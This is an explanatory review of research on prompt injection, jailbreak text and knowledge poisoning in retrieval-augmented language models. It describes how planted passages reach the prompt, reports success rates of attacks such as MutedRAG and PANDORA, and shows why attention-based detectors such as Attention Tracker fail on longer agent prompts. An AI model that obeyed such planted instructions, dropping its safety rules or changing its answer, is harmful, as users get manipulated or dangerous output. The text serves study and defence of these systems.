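# Why a retrieval-augmented model may ignore jailbreak text among relevant passages

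## How retrieved text reaches the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using a prompt that includes passages fetched from a document collection. The collection's operator can update it without retraining the model. It may hold web pages, company files, e-mails or encyclopaedia articles, so an outsider who can edit a public page or send an e-mail may end up supplying part of the prompt.

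Suppose a user asks such a system in what year the Suez Canal opened. The search step returns five passages. Four are ordinary accounts of the canal, and they give the year as 1869. The fifth resembles them, but an outsider has planted in it a request for weapon-making instructions and an appeal to the model to drop its safety rules. The model reads all five passages together with the question, and several things can happen:

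- The model answers "1869" and does nothing about the planted request.
- It obeys the injected text and writes the forbidden content.
- It refuses to reply, or replies that it cannot answer.
- It mixes the two, giving the year and also complying with some of the request.
- It does neither, for instance by producing an incoherent reply or a year that appears in none of the passages.

Researchers classify these outcomes differently. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) has three classes (abstention, correct answer, manipulated answer) and no separate one for a mixed reply. De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024), in *Rag 'n Roll*, did count mixed replies separately. They planted documents that stated a false answer to each of 119 questions, then put the questions to a RAG system running Llama 3 8B. The system gave the expected answer in 42.9% of cases, the false one in 19.3%, both in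 18.5% and neither in 19.3%. In most of the last group, about 15% of all replies, the model said it could not answer. Without planted documents that share was 14.2%, so the false documents hardly changed how often the model abstained. The share of correct answers, however, fell from 74.8% to 42.9%.

A low count of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of how many users got a proper answer. In that experiment, 80.7% of replies were not clearly the attacker's, but only about half of those were clearly right. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) separately labels whether a reply endorses the attacker's claim, whether it agrees with the reference answer, and whether it abstains. These labels are not equally reliable. On clear cases, an automated judge and human auditors agreed well about endorsement and abstention (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was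 0.74 and 0.72), but only moderately about whether the reply matched the reference answer (0.40). A refusal can also be what the attacker wants. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) cites work in which a single planted document reliably made a system refuse questions the attacker had chosen.

### From the document collection to the prompt

A RAG system works in two phases, which *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) calls offline indexing and online inference. Indexing happens before any question arrives.

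The system first splits documents into chunks, because whole documents are too long and mostly irrelevant to the query. De Stefano and colleagues reviewed three popular software frameworks, including LangChain, which cuts at line breaks, then at spaces if a piece is still too long, and finally at the maximum length. Their default settings were chunks of 1,000 characters with an overlap of 200, which makes it more likely that a sentence at a boundary stays whole in at least one chunk. Splitting can also separate a planted command from the on-topic sentences around it, and the chunk containing the command must then rank high enough to be retrieved based on its own text.

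Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meaning get similar vectors. The system stores these in a database. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and scores every candidate chunk against it. A common score is cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the vector of the question and v is the vector of the chunk. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when the two vectors point the same way. Some systems use the dot product u · v instead. Others use BM25, an older method that scores a text by the words it shares with the question, or a weighted sum of BM25 and vector scores.

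The system then keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, called the top-k context. Researchers often set k to five; the default in *Rag 'n Roll* was six. Because chunks compete for these places, the same injected text may get in easily when the collection holds little about a question and miss when it holds a great deal. Large systems search approximately, which adds an element of chance. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) timed an exact search of 500,000 documents at 70.5 milliseconds per question and an approximate one at 0.7 milliseconds. The approximate search compares the question with only a fraction of the documents, so it can miss a text that would have ranked in the top five.

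Many systems add a reranker, a slower and more thorough model that reorders the first results before the final cut. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline in which the retriever passed ten product descriptions to a reranker, which passed five to the generator, the model that writes the reply. Their reranker was itself a language model, so the injected text could manipulate it too. With the ten candidates held fixed, reranking raised the average success rate of seven attack methods by 16.5 percentage points, and cutting the list to five then lowered it by 4.6 points.

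In the last step, the software assembles the prompt. In the simplest mode, which developers call "stuffing", it copies all k chunks and the question into one template. De Stefano and colleagues list three alternatives in LangChain. The model can draft an answer from the first chunk and revise it with each later one, or it can answer from every chunk separately and then either merge the answers or score them and keep the best. Only stuffing puts a jailbreak request alongside all the clean passages, and the canal example assumes this mode. In the other modes, the model may receive the planted request alone or with only a draft answer.

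Assembling the prompt can also drop text. Palanisamy and colleagues regard ordering, truncation and limited prompt space as neglected weak points because they determine which evidence the model sees. Experimenters have to account for this. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) limited each source to 450 characters and shortened the planted pages so that the instruction at the end remained. Simply cutting each page after 450 characters could have removed the instruction and left a harmless page.

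### One sequence of tokens

The model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. The template may set off the passages with headings, tags or quotation marks, but these are tokens too. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, contrasts language models with databases, which can keep data separate from commands. A web form that pastes a visitor's input into a database command is open to attack, because the input may itself contain a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the input to the database engine as a value, which the engine never runs. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can mark passages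 as data, or train a model to put the operator's instructions first, but in David C's view such measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make, and prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

The missing boundary does not by itself explain why a model obeys a command in a retrieved passage, because the prompt's format neither forces the model to obey nor stops it. Training and the rest of the prompt determine how likely the model is to obey. Researchers therefore report how often models obey, whereas a database engineer could report whether a vulnerability is open or closed.

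### What injected text tries to change

This literature describes three kinds of injected text, each with a different target. Jailbreak text targets the model's safety behaviour. In the canal example, it is meant to elicit weapon-making instructions that the model would normally withhold. An indirect prompt injection targets the task. It might direct the model to advertise a travel agency instead of answering, which breaks no safety rule but is not what the user asked for. It is called "indirect" because the instruction arrives in outside content rather than from the user. Knowledge poisoning targets the answer and doesn't require an instruction. A page falsely stating that the canal opened in 1879 would be enough.

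The categories overlap. Jailbreak text in a retrieved page has the form of indirect prompt injection, since it is an instruction hidden in outside content. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, still treats "indirect jailbreak" as a separate class because it targets the model's safety alignment. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes jailbreaking from its own method, which plants false statements. For comparison, it also tests planted instructions to give a particular false answer, which have the form of prompt injection but the aim of knowledge poisoning.

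That comparison shows how easy it is to misread results across the categories when one kind of text reaches the model more often than another. On Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, false statements produced the attacker's answer for 97% of the targeted questions and instructions did so for 62%. Some of that gap may come from retrieval, because the instructions filled only about 73% of the five places in the context, against 96% for the false statements. On HotpotQA, a second set of questions, both kinds filled practically every place, and the gap shrank to 99% against 93%. Zou and colleagues also planted five texts per question and retrieved five, so in most of these runs the model had few or no clean passages to prefer. The canal example is different because it has one planted passage among four clean ones.

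### Two conditions and two success rates

Injected text can have an effect only if the search step retrieves it and the model then acts on it. Zou and colleagues named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and each one failed alone in their weakest comparison methods. When the planted text was a copy of the question, it filled all five retrieval places on Natural Questions, but the attacker's answer appeared for only 3% of questions. Texts made with a method borrowed from jailbreak research were never retrieved, and the attacker's answer appeared for 2% of questions.

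Many experiments skip the first condition by placing the injected text directly in the prompt. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that such tests measure only what happens after retrieval, when the bottleneck is whether the text would be retrieved at all. Yin and colleagues measured the difference in their product-search pipeline. They added a fixed overriding instruction to product descriptions to try to get those products recommended. With BM25 as the retriever, 50.5% of the altered descriptions reached the top ten results, 15.5% got past the reranker to the generator, and 12.0% led to a recommendation. When the researchers guaranteed each description a place in the top ten, 41.0% led to a recommendation.

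The success rate fell from 41.0% to 12.0% because the full pipeline mostly kept the text away from the generator, not because the model resisted it. Of the descriptions that did reach the generator in the full pipeline, about 77% succeeded (12.0 divided by 15.5), compared with about 63% in the easier test. The 77% rests on only about 31 cases, but it is a reason not to infer a model's behaviour from an overall rate.

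Two measures keep these things apart. The attack success rate is the share of all targeted questions on which the attacker's intended outcome occurs. The conditional success rate is the same share, counted only over questions whose top-k context contains the injected text. They are linked by a simple identity:

attack success rate = share of questions reached × conditional success rate

Chen and colleagues planted 60 documents in a collection of two million. At least one reached the top five results for 74.00% of questions, and the model, Llama 3.1 8B, promoted the attacker's claim in 42.28% of those cases. The overall success rate, the product of the two, was 31.29%. Another version of the documents reached the top five for more questions, 88.89%, but the model promoted the claim in only 26.08% of those cases, so the overall rate fell to 23.18%. For AI agents that store memories between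 sessions, *Hidden in Memory* (2026) multiplies three rates: how often the text enters memory, how often the agent later retrieves it, and how often the agent then uses it.

The identity holds exactly only if the attacker's outcome never occurs without the injected text. In general, if r is the share of questions reached, c the conditional success rate and b the rate at which the same outcome turns up anyway on the questions not reached, then

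attack success rate = r × c + (1 − r) × b

The 2% that Zou and colleagues recorded for texts that were never retrieved is an example of b, since models sometimes make mistakes that happen to match the attacker's chosen answer. Their 3% for copies of the question is therefore hardly distinguishable from no effect. *ToxicRAG* (2026) accounts for this by counting a success only when the model did not give the attacker's answer before the poisoning. It also matters which documents count as having "reached" the model. The retrieval figures in *ToxicRAG* include planted documents written for other questions, and a conditional rate computed over those cases would make the model look more resistant than it is.

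A model that ignores jailbreak text has a low conditional success rate, which can only be shown by experiments that confirm the text reached the prompt. Zhou and colleagues ran such an experiment with harmless injected tasks. They selected 104 cases in which the planted page ranked in the top five, and tested them on two small models with two prompts each. They confirmed no case of a model carrying out the injected task, but left four of the 104 unresolved in every combination of model and prompt. Their method limits what this result shows, because they set their test of success after seeing preliminary labels and used models that got only 38% to 52% of answers right on the ordinary task with clean passages. Five replies that first looked like successes lacked the enciphered text that the injected task called for. In those cases the models may have tried to obey and failed, and a success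 rate does not distinguish that from ignoring the request.

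## Tests of jailbreak text placed among relevant passages

The claim that a model may ignore jailbreak text in its context comes from Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, which presents MutedRAG, an attack meant to make a RAG system refuse harmless questions. The attacker plants a request for forbidden content, such as bomb-making instructions, and relies on the model's safety training to make it decline the whole prompt. Suo and colleagues write that including such a request in the top-k context may not be enough, because the model may prioritize the user's question, answer it from the other relevant passages, and ignore the request.

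The MutedRAG paper offers this claim as a reason for the attack's design but reports no test of it. Every MutedRAG text in the experiments combined a forbidden request with framing, extra wording intended to turn the model away from the user's question and towards that request. A test of the claim would place the same request in the same contexts with and without the framing. The experiments show only how often a model still answers the user's question when the framing is present.

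### The MutedRAG experiments

Suo and colleagues used three question sets: Natural Questions (NQ); HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from more than one article; and MS-MARCO, which comes with passages from web pages. They tested eight models, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and retrieved five texts per question. The forbidden requests came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful requests. They prompted the models to answer briefly and to say so if they did not know. Any reply that gave the user no answer, including a plain "I don't know", counted as a success for the attacker.

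Before planting any text, the researchers ran all the questions and discarded those the system could not answer (42.8% on HotpotQA, 13.2% on NQ and 13.0% on MS-MARCO). They attacked the remaining questions in two settings. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and plants one text per question. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's internal parameters and plants fewer texts, each aimed at a group of similar questions. The table shows the results for GPT-4. The share of questions reached can be calculated from the two success rates.

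| Question set | Setting | Unanswerable without an attack | Questions reached | Conditional success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Black-box | 42.8% | 100% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| NQ | Black-box | 13.2% | 94.8% | 26.8% | 25.4% |
| MS-MARCO | Black-box | 13.0% | 81.0% | 30.4% | 24.6% |
| HotpotQA | White-box | 42.8% | 97.8% | 80.7% | 78.9% |
| NQ | White-box | 13.2% | 67.7% | 44.3% | 30.0% |
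| MS-MARCO | White-box | 13.0% | 43.1% | 43.4% | 18.7% |

In the black-box setting, GPT-4 still answered in about seven out of ten cases on NQ and MS-MARCO with the planted text in its context, even though the text's framing was meant to prevent this. These answers are the paper's best evidence that a model can ignore jailbreak text, but the evidence is incomplete because Suo and colleagues do not report whether the answers were correct.

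On HotpotQA, GPT-4 answered in only about two cases in ten. The other seven models also refused most often on this set, which had by far the most unanswerable questions. Suo and colleagues removed those questions before the attack, but the search step may have found weak evidence for many of the remaining ones. Weak evidence may give injected text more influence, but this is an inference they did not test. Three question sets are too few to establish it, and the sets differ in other ways, including how their questions are built.

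The paper's comparison of retrievers offers some further support. On HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, the conditional success rate was 94.7% with the default retriever, 77.7% with a second and 63.5% with a third. All three retrieved planted texts for more than 99% of questions, and the questions and model stayed the same, so the difference probably came from the rest of the context. One retriever may have found better clean passages, placed the planted text elsewhere in the list, or let in fewer texts planted for other questions. The paper has no figures that would separate these possibilities.

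Suo and colleagues also planted a second kind of text for comparison, adapted from the method of Zou and colleagues. It only claimed that the answer was unavailable, with no forbidden request or framing. GPT-4 nearly always answered anyway, so the conditional success rate was 1.6% on HotpotQA, 3.7% on NQ and 2.4% on MS-MARCO. LLaMA-2-7B was much easier to mislead, with rates between 52.5% and 75.2%. Vicuna-7B, which is the same size, had rates between 15.5% and 32.4%, so size alone does not explain the difference. Something in the MutedRAG texts made a large difference for GPT-4, but these texts differ from the comparison texts in both the request and the framing. Only a test of the bare request could show which mattered.

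Suo and colleagues used one list of answerable questions for all eight models, so the list may include questions that GPT-4 would have declined without any attack. Such questions cannot explain much of the 79.3% on HotpotQA, because GPT-4 declined few of the same questions when the planted text was of the second kind.

### A worked decomposition

The last row of the table shows how far an overall rate can mislead. On MS-MARCO in the white-box setting, the attack made GPT-4 deny an answer on 18.7% of the targeted questions, and on 43.4% of those whose context contained a planted text. The share of questions reached was therefore

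0.187 / 0.434 ≈ 0.43

In numbers of questions, the 6,070 targets divide as follows:

- For 3,454, the search step returned no planted text.
- For 1,481, it returned at least one, and GPT-4 answered anyway.
- For 1,135, it returned at least one, and GPT-4 denied an answer.

Only the 1,481 questions in the second group, 24% of the total, can count as evidence that GPT-4 ignored jailbreak text. The overall rate alone suggests that GPT-4 withstood the attack on 81% of questions, but in 70% of those cases there was no attack to withstand.

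The black-box setting had a higher overall success rate (24.6%) than the white-box setting but a lower conditional rate (30.4%). White-box texts were retrieved for about half as many questions but succeeded more often when retrieved. This doesn't prove they were more persuasive, because the two conditional rates cover different questions. GPT-4 may have been easier to influence on the questions for which white-box texts were retrieved.

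### Larger k and the appeal to attention

Adding more clean passages did not defend against the attack when Suo and colleagues tried it on HotpotQA. The attack's conditional success rate had stayed above 84% between k = 1 and k = 5, and both its overall and conditional success rates rose when they increased k further. If clean passages drew the model back to the user's question, adding more should have lowered these rates.

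Suo and colleagues explain that the planted texts are easily retrieved and readily provoke refusals, so the model focuses more on the jailbreak request. They suggest that GPT-4 and Gemini resisted better because these models attend more to the user's question. Both explanations are conjecture, since they did not measure attention weights. The second also fits their results poorly, because Gemini's conditional rate on HotpotQA was 91.4%, and Vicuna-33B, an open model, had lower rates than Gemini on all three question sets.

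The rise may have a simpler explanation. In the black-box setting, the HotpotQA collection held 4,232 planted texts at once, one for each targeted question. A larger k may have retrieved texts planted for other questions along with clean passages, putting several forbidden requests in one prompt. Suo and colleagues do not report how many planted texts each context contained, so their result does not show what happens when the number of clean passages grows around a single planted text.

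### The same attack on newer models

In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran MutedRAG on nine models and found that it has become much less effective since the June 2023 version of GPT-4. On NQ, it succeeded for 74.8% of questions with Llama 3 8B, the oldest of the nine, and for between 5.6% and 19.7% with the other eight. The rate was 11.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 5.6% for GPT-5.2.

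These rates cover all questions, but they can be used to estimate how often the attack succeeds when the planted text is retrieved. Li and colleagues count a success only if the search step retrieves that text, so it must have been retrieved for at least 74.8% of questions in the runs with Llama 3 8B. If all nine models received the same retrieved passages, the same minimum applies to the runs with GPT-5.2. The attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 when the text was retrieved was then at most 5.6 / 74.8, or about 7.5%, so the model did not refuse in more than nine out of ten cases where its context contained a framed jailbreak request.

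GPT-5.2 does not ignore all planted text. In the same comparison, an attack based on the method of Zou and colleagues, which uses plausible statements instead of commands, made GPT-5.2 refuse 42.8% of questions. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because that method normally plants five documents per question. Still, the order is the reverse of what Suo and colleagues found for GPT-4 on NQ, where framed requests worked far better than statements. Li and colleagues attribute the declining effectiveness of explicit instructions to training that teaches models to distinguish a user's instructions from commands in the context. Such training would do less to stop a model from relying on a passage that reads like ordinary evidence.

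### Instructions without supporting passages

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *PIDP-Attack*, much as Suo and colleagues do, that a model working from harmless passages frequently ignores an injected instruction if no retrieved passage supports it. Their attacker, however, intercepts the user's question and appends the instruction to it, telling the model to answer a different question instead. The attacker also plants passages that give a false answer to that other question.

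To test the instruction alone, Wang and colleagues left out the planted passages. They ran three small models on three question sets, both without passages and with clean passages only, using 100 sampled questions for each combination of model and question set. Averaged over the nine combinations, the instruction succeeded in 9.7% of cases without passages and 45.8% with clean ones. Retrieval raised the rate in seven combinations, with the rate for Llama 3.1 8B on NQ rising from 0% to 90%. It lowered the rate in two, more clearly for Qwen2-7B on HotpotQA, where the rate fell from 74% to 41%.

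The test's design explains much of the apparent conflict between this result and the idea that clean passages protect the model. The search step received the altered question, so it tended to fetch clean passages about the attacker's topic instead of the original question. The scoring was also lenient, because a reply counted as a success if it contained the attacker's false answer or even one significant word from the attacker's question. A reply that only drifted towards the new topic would therefore have counted. Wang and colleagues chose this measure because success under their strict one, which requires the exact false answer, often falls to nearly zero when no planted passage supplies that answer.

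In six of the nine combinations, the instruction had no effect even when the model had no passages to work from, so competition from relevant text can't explain why the models ignored it there. The ablation therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper makes, which is that an instruction can sometimes change the subject, but a model seldom produces a particular falsehood unless its context contains it.

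With the planted passages restored, the attack worked on most models. When Wang and colleagues planted a single passage for MS-MARCO, the search step often missed it and the success rate was about 30%. With five planted passages, the rate passed 90%. On NQ and HotpotQA, two were enough for more than 95%. They also varied k while keeping the number of planted passages at five. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, success on MS-MARCO fell from 97% at k = 5 to 82% at k = 10. At k = 5, planted passages filled about four of the five places on average, while at k = 10 at least half the passages had to be clean. We would expect this drop if clean passages dilute planted ones. It is easier to interpret than the rise that Suo and colleagues saw, because the number of planted passages was fixed. However, five false passages that support one another differ from one jailbreak request among four accounts of the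 Suez Canal.

### Planted pages that reached the top five

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues is closer to the canal example, because the instruction was in a retrieved page and the other sources were clean. The user's task was to check a scientific claim against research abstracts. The model had 128 tokens to say whether the sources supported the claim, contradicted it or gave too little information, and to explain its answer. Only one of the two prompts warned the model that retrieved material was untrusted. Although 104 planted pages entered the top five, no model demonstrably carried out the injected task with either prompt.

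Counting all four unresolved cases as successes would raise the rate to only 3.8%. Each case asked for text in a substitution cipher without fully specifying the substitution, so the automated check could not determine whether a reply complied. The same four were also unresolved when the model received only clean passages, which means the fault lay in the test.

The weakness of the models is a more serious problem. The weaker one, Qwen3-4B, labeled no more than 40% of the claims correctly from clean passages, while random guessing among the three labels would get about 33%. When a model can barely do the user's task, its results give little evidence that it would follow that task over the attacker's. The injected tasks were also harmless, so the experiment doesn't show how a model treats a forbidden request. Zhou and colleagues relied on automated checks because the two human reviewers they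 had planned to use were unavailable.

### Evidence on the other side

In other experiments, models have obeyed a single planted instruction. Chang and colleagues added one document to a collection, telling the model to answer "Yes" whatever the question was. They counted only questions that the model did not already answer that way with the clean collection. For most models and question sets, the success rate was often close to 100%. Any other passages in the context were clean, and they did not prevent this. Models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable than those without such training. However, answering "Yes" is about as easy as a task can be, and it broke no safety rule. A jailbreak request has to overcome both the user's question and the model's training to refuse.

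An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, studied jailbreak text in the user's own question. They chose 50 harmful questions that Llama 3 8B refused both with and without retrieved documents, and used two automated methods to find additional text that would make the model comply. Text found without documents often worked when the model was given no documents, but usually failed when they added documents, no matter how many. The pattern was the same for Mistral 7B, with a smaller gap.

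Relevant documents did not make the model immune to jailbreak text. When An and colleagues searched for jailbreak text with five documents already in the prompt, the text they found often succeeded with those documents. It did worse when the altered question caused the retrieval step to return different documents, but still better than text found with no documents in the prompt. Such text seems to depend closely on the exact prompt it was made for, and adding documents changes that prompt. Unlike in the canal example, the user's question was itself harmful, so the model had no harmless question to return to if the attack failed.

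In another part of their study, An and colleagues found that retrieval made models less safe. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions without jailbreak text, first alone and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Unsafe replies from Llama 3 8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The rate was 7.9% even when automated judges found nothing unsafe in the paragraphs. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources differs from the situations in which the model learned to refuse. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, found that this effect depends on the model. They supplied documents that were on the topic of a harmful question but did not contain the answer. Compared with using no documents, unsafe replies rose for Qwen2.5-7B and slightly for Phi-4, but stayed about the same or fell for three other models.

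In *PANDORA*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) built customised versions of ChatGPT and gave them files of forbidden material. These versions answered harmful questions in detail in 64.3% of tests with GPT-3.5 and 34.8% with GPT-4, compared with 3.0% and 1.0% when the same questions were put directly to ChatGPT. The researchers ran 100 tests for each of four kinds of forbidden content and judged the replies by hand. GPT-4's rate ranged from 19% for adult content to 56% for privacy violations.

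This shows that retrieved material can weaken a model's refusals, but the test conditions favoured the attacker. Deng and colleagues supplied all the files and wrote the operator's instructions, which told the model to answer from those files. They included no clean passages alongside the planted ones. Their question also asked for the forbidden content, whereas a user who asks about the Suez Canal gives the model a different task.

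### Telling "ignored" from other failures

Suppose the canal question produces a reply with no weapon-making instructions in it. This can come about in four ways, and an experimenter needs a different check for each:

- **Not retrieved.** The injected text never entered the prompt. A record of the top-k context settles this.
- **Not understood.** The text was in the prompt, but the model could not make out or perform the task. The experimenter can give the model the same task directly, using a harmless one so that safety training does not interfere.
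- **Refused.** The model reacted to the request by declining. The reply usually reveals this, although a vague "I can't answer that" may have another cause.
- **Ignored.** The model answered the user's question as it would have done without the injected text. Only a comparison with its answer from clean passages alone can show this.

The cause determines how far the result applies to other systems. If the search step missed the text, a different retriever or better wording may get it retrieved. When Chang and colleagues removed the part of their document that made it easy to retrieve, the same instruction had a success rate of zero. If the model failed to understand the task, a more capable model may carry it out. Such a failure may explain the five replies in which Zhou and colleagues found no correctly enciphered text.

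Refusal is the outcome easiest to confuse with ignoring the jailbreak text, because the attacker gets no forbidden content in either case. But only a model that ignores the text gives the user the year 1869. Wang and colleagues found that some models built with a strong emphasis on safety refused under all the attacks tested, so the attack success rate was close to zero. A model that answered every user correctly would also have a rate close to zero.

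Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish refusals caused by a model's unwillingness to help with a harmful request from those caused by its inability to find the answer in the documents. They tested five models on 346 harmful questions. Without documents, the models gave the correct harmful answer to between 6.4% and 26.0% of the questions. With randomly chosen, harmless documents, the range fell to between 0.3% and 3.2%, but when one of the documents contained the answer, it rose to between 41.0% and 90.7%. The random documents had therefore not made the models unwilling to answer, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that such cases should not count as real safety. Suo and colleagues mixed the two causes by counting "I don't know" as a success, so some of the replies they credit to the model's safety training may come from a model that was confused about what its passages said.

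An and colleagues found the same problem with Gemma-7B. It had the second-lowest share of unsafe replies among their eleven models when given retrieved documents. They then gave each model harmless questions along with passages that contained the answers. Gemma-7B refused 22.2% of the questions and answered only 42.5% correctly, while none of the other models refused more than 4.7%. Much of its apparent safety came from failing to find the answer in the documents.

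## How attention is shared and how a model comes to obey a passage

Suo and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 resisted their attack because it attends more to the user's question, but they did not measure attention. Attention in a language model is a calculation that anyone with access to the model's parameters can inspect and alter. Researchers who have done so find that attention affects whether a model obeys injected text, but that a model can also attend to a command without obeying it.

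### The attention formula

A language model represents each token as a vector and revises that vector layer by layer. Attention is the step in which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry out this step separately.

Within one head, the model computes three more vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the kind of information the token needs, the key represents the kind it holds, and the value represents the content it passes on. The model learns how to compute all three during training.

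Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, give the standard formula for the attention that the last token of a prompt pays to every other token. The head first scores each token i:

sᵢ = (qₙ · kᵢ) / √d

Here qₙ is the query of the last token, kᵢ is the key of token i, and d is the number of entries in each key. The score is high when the query and the key point in similar directions. Dividing by √d keeps scores from growing merely because the vectors have many entries. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

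αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. The head's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

y = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

Most studies look at the prompt's last token because the model predicts the first word of its reply from that token's vector. It is also the only token that can draw on the whole prompt, since each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones.

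### A worked example with one head

Suppose the prompt contains only retrieved passages of equal length and the model has a single head. All tokens in the clean passages have the same score, and the score of every injected token differs from it by an amount D. With m clean passages, the injected passage's share of the attention is

share = exp(D) / (exp(D) + m)

| Score of the injected passage | Share among 4 clean passages | Share among 19 clean passages |
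|---|---|---|
| Lower by 2 | 3% | 0.7% |
| Equal | 20% | 5% |
| Higher by 2 | 65% | 28% |

If an injected passage and four clean ones have equal scores, the injected passage gets a fifth of the weight. If its score is 2 higher than the others, it gets exp(2), or about 7.39, times the weight of each clean passage, so its share is 7.39 / (7.39 + 4), or about 65%. With nineteen clean passages, the same score difference gives it 7.39 / (7.39 + 19), or about 28%.

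Clean passages therefore dilute an injected one, but a fairly small rise in its score can cancel the effect. The injected passage needs a score lead of about 3.6 instead of 2 to keep its 65% share when the number of clean passages grows from four to nineteen. Length also matters because a passage's share is the sum of its tokens' shares. At equal scores, an injected passage twice as long as each of four clean ones would get 33% of the attention instead of 20%.

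### What the example leaves out

In a real prompt, the user's question, the operator's instructions and the words of the template also take up some of the attention weight. Real models also have many heads: Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, has 336, and Llama 3 8B has 1,024. One head may give the injected passage most of its weight while another gives it almost none, so an average over all heads can hide a large change in a few.

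After the first layer, a token's vector contains information from earlier tokens. If the planted passage comes first, the vectors of the four accounts of the canal may contain some information from it, and attention to those accounts can pass that information on to later tokens.

The example also ignores the values. Suppose the injected passage gets 65% of the weight, but its values are only a fifth as large as those of the clean passages and point in the same direction. It then supplies only about 27% of the head's output. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, took this into account by measuring contributions instead of weights alone:

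contribution of text T = (y_T · y) / ‖y‖²

Here y is the combined output of all heads in a layer, and y_T is the part that comes from the tokens of T. The contributions of all the texts in a prompt add up to 1.

A head's attention weights do not reveal what the head passes on. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers implanted a false name by altering a model's internal vectors. Heads that copy names from the prompt still attended to the true name at least as strongly as before, but their output now carried the false one. The researchers altered the model itself and not its prompt, so this was not a prompt injection.

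### Why attention is not obedience

To refuse the weapon request in the canal example, or to recognise it as irrelevant to the question, the model needs attention to carry information from the request's tokens to the last token. The request can therefore receive a large attention weight whether the model obeys it, refuses it or dismisses it. MutedRAG depends on the model detecting the forbidden request, because the attacker wants a refusal.

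In some experiments, models attended more to a harmful request when they refused it than when they complied. Hu and colleagues studied 100 harmful requests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An automated attack added 60 tokens of jailbreak text to each request and gradually improved it. The researchers calculated the ratio of the attention on the request to the attention it had received before the jailbreak text was added. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end. The jailbreak text stayed the same length, so dilution by extra tokens cannot explain the fall.

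*DETAM* (2025) reports that the five attention heads most sensitive to jailbreaks attended much less to a harmful request when the prompt prioritized helpfulness than when it prioritized safety.

In both studies, the harmful request came from the user. In the canal example, more attention to the weapon request might make the model more likely to refuse, while more attention to the appeal to drop the safety rules might make it more likely to obey. A single attention figure for the whole passage would hide this difference.

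### Attention Tracker

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) compared normal prompts with prompts in which an attacker had added a command to the data the model was meant to process. For each attention head, they added up the weights from the last token to the original instruction. In Llama 3 8B, some heads gave the instruction much less weight when the injected command was present, and attention moved to the command. They call this the distraction effect. Attack types that succeeded more often also left less total attention on the original instruction.

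Only a few heads show the effect clearly. The researchers selected heads whose average weight on normal prompts, minus four standard deviations, exceeded their average weight on attacked prompts plus four standard deviations. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of heads passed, or roughly three.

To detect attacks, they averaged the weight that these heads gave to the instruction and treated a low average as a warning. They judged the detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random normal prompt (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On a public set of short prompts, the selected heads of Llama 3 8B reached 0.986, while an average over all its heads reached 0.821.

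Hung and colleagues also varied the length of the data and found that attention to the instruction fell much more slowly than the length grew. In the worked example, though, going from five equally scored passages to twenty cuts each one's share to a quarter. The selected heads probably score the instruction well above the surrounding text, so adding ordinary text would take little weight from it.

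This evidence is correlational. The researchers observed that attention shifts when attacks succeed, but the shift could accompany obedience without causing it. They also compared different types of attack, so their results don't show whether a single attack fails on the same prompts where attention stays on the instruction.

The pattern is less clear in longer prompts. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) retested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks using tools whose output sometimes contains injected commands. Averaged over five models, the AUROC was 0.97 on the short prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo, which is close to guessing. Selecting the heads on AgentDojo's own data raised it only to 0.62.

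One reason may be that attention doesn't always move away from the user's task. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads gave the task a larger share of their attention when an AgentDojo prompt contained an attack. Attention Tracker discards such heads, whereas Kawasaki and Lee's classifier uses all heads and weights each separately. It reached 0.94 when trained on AgentDojo.

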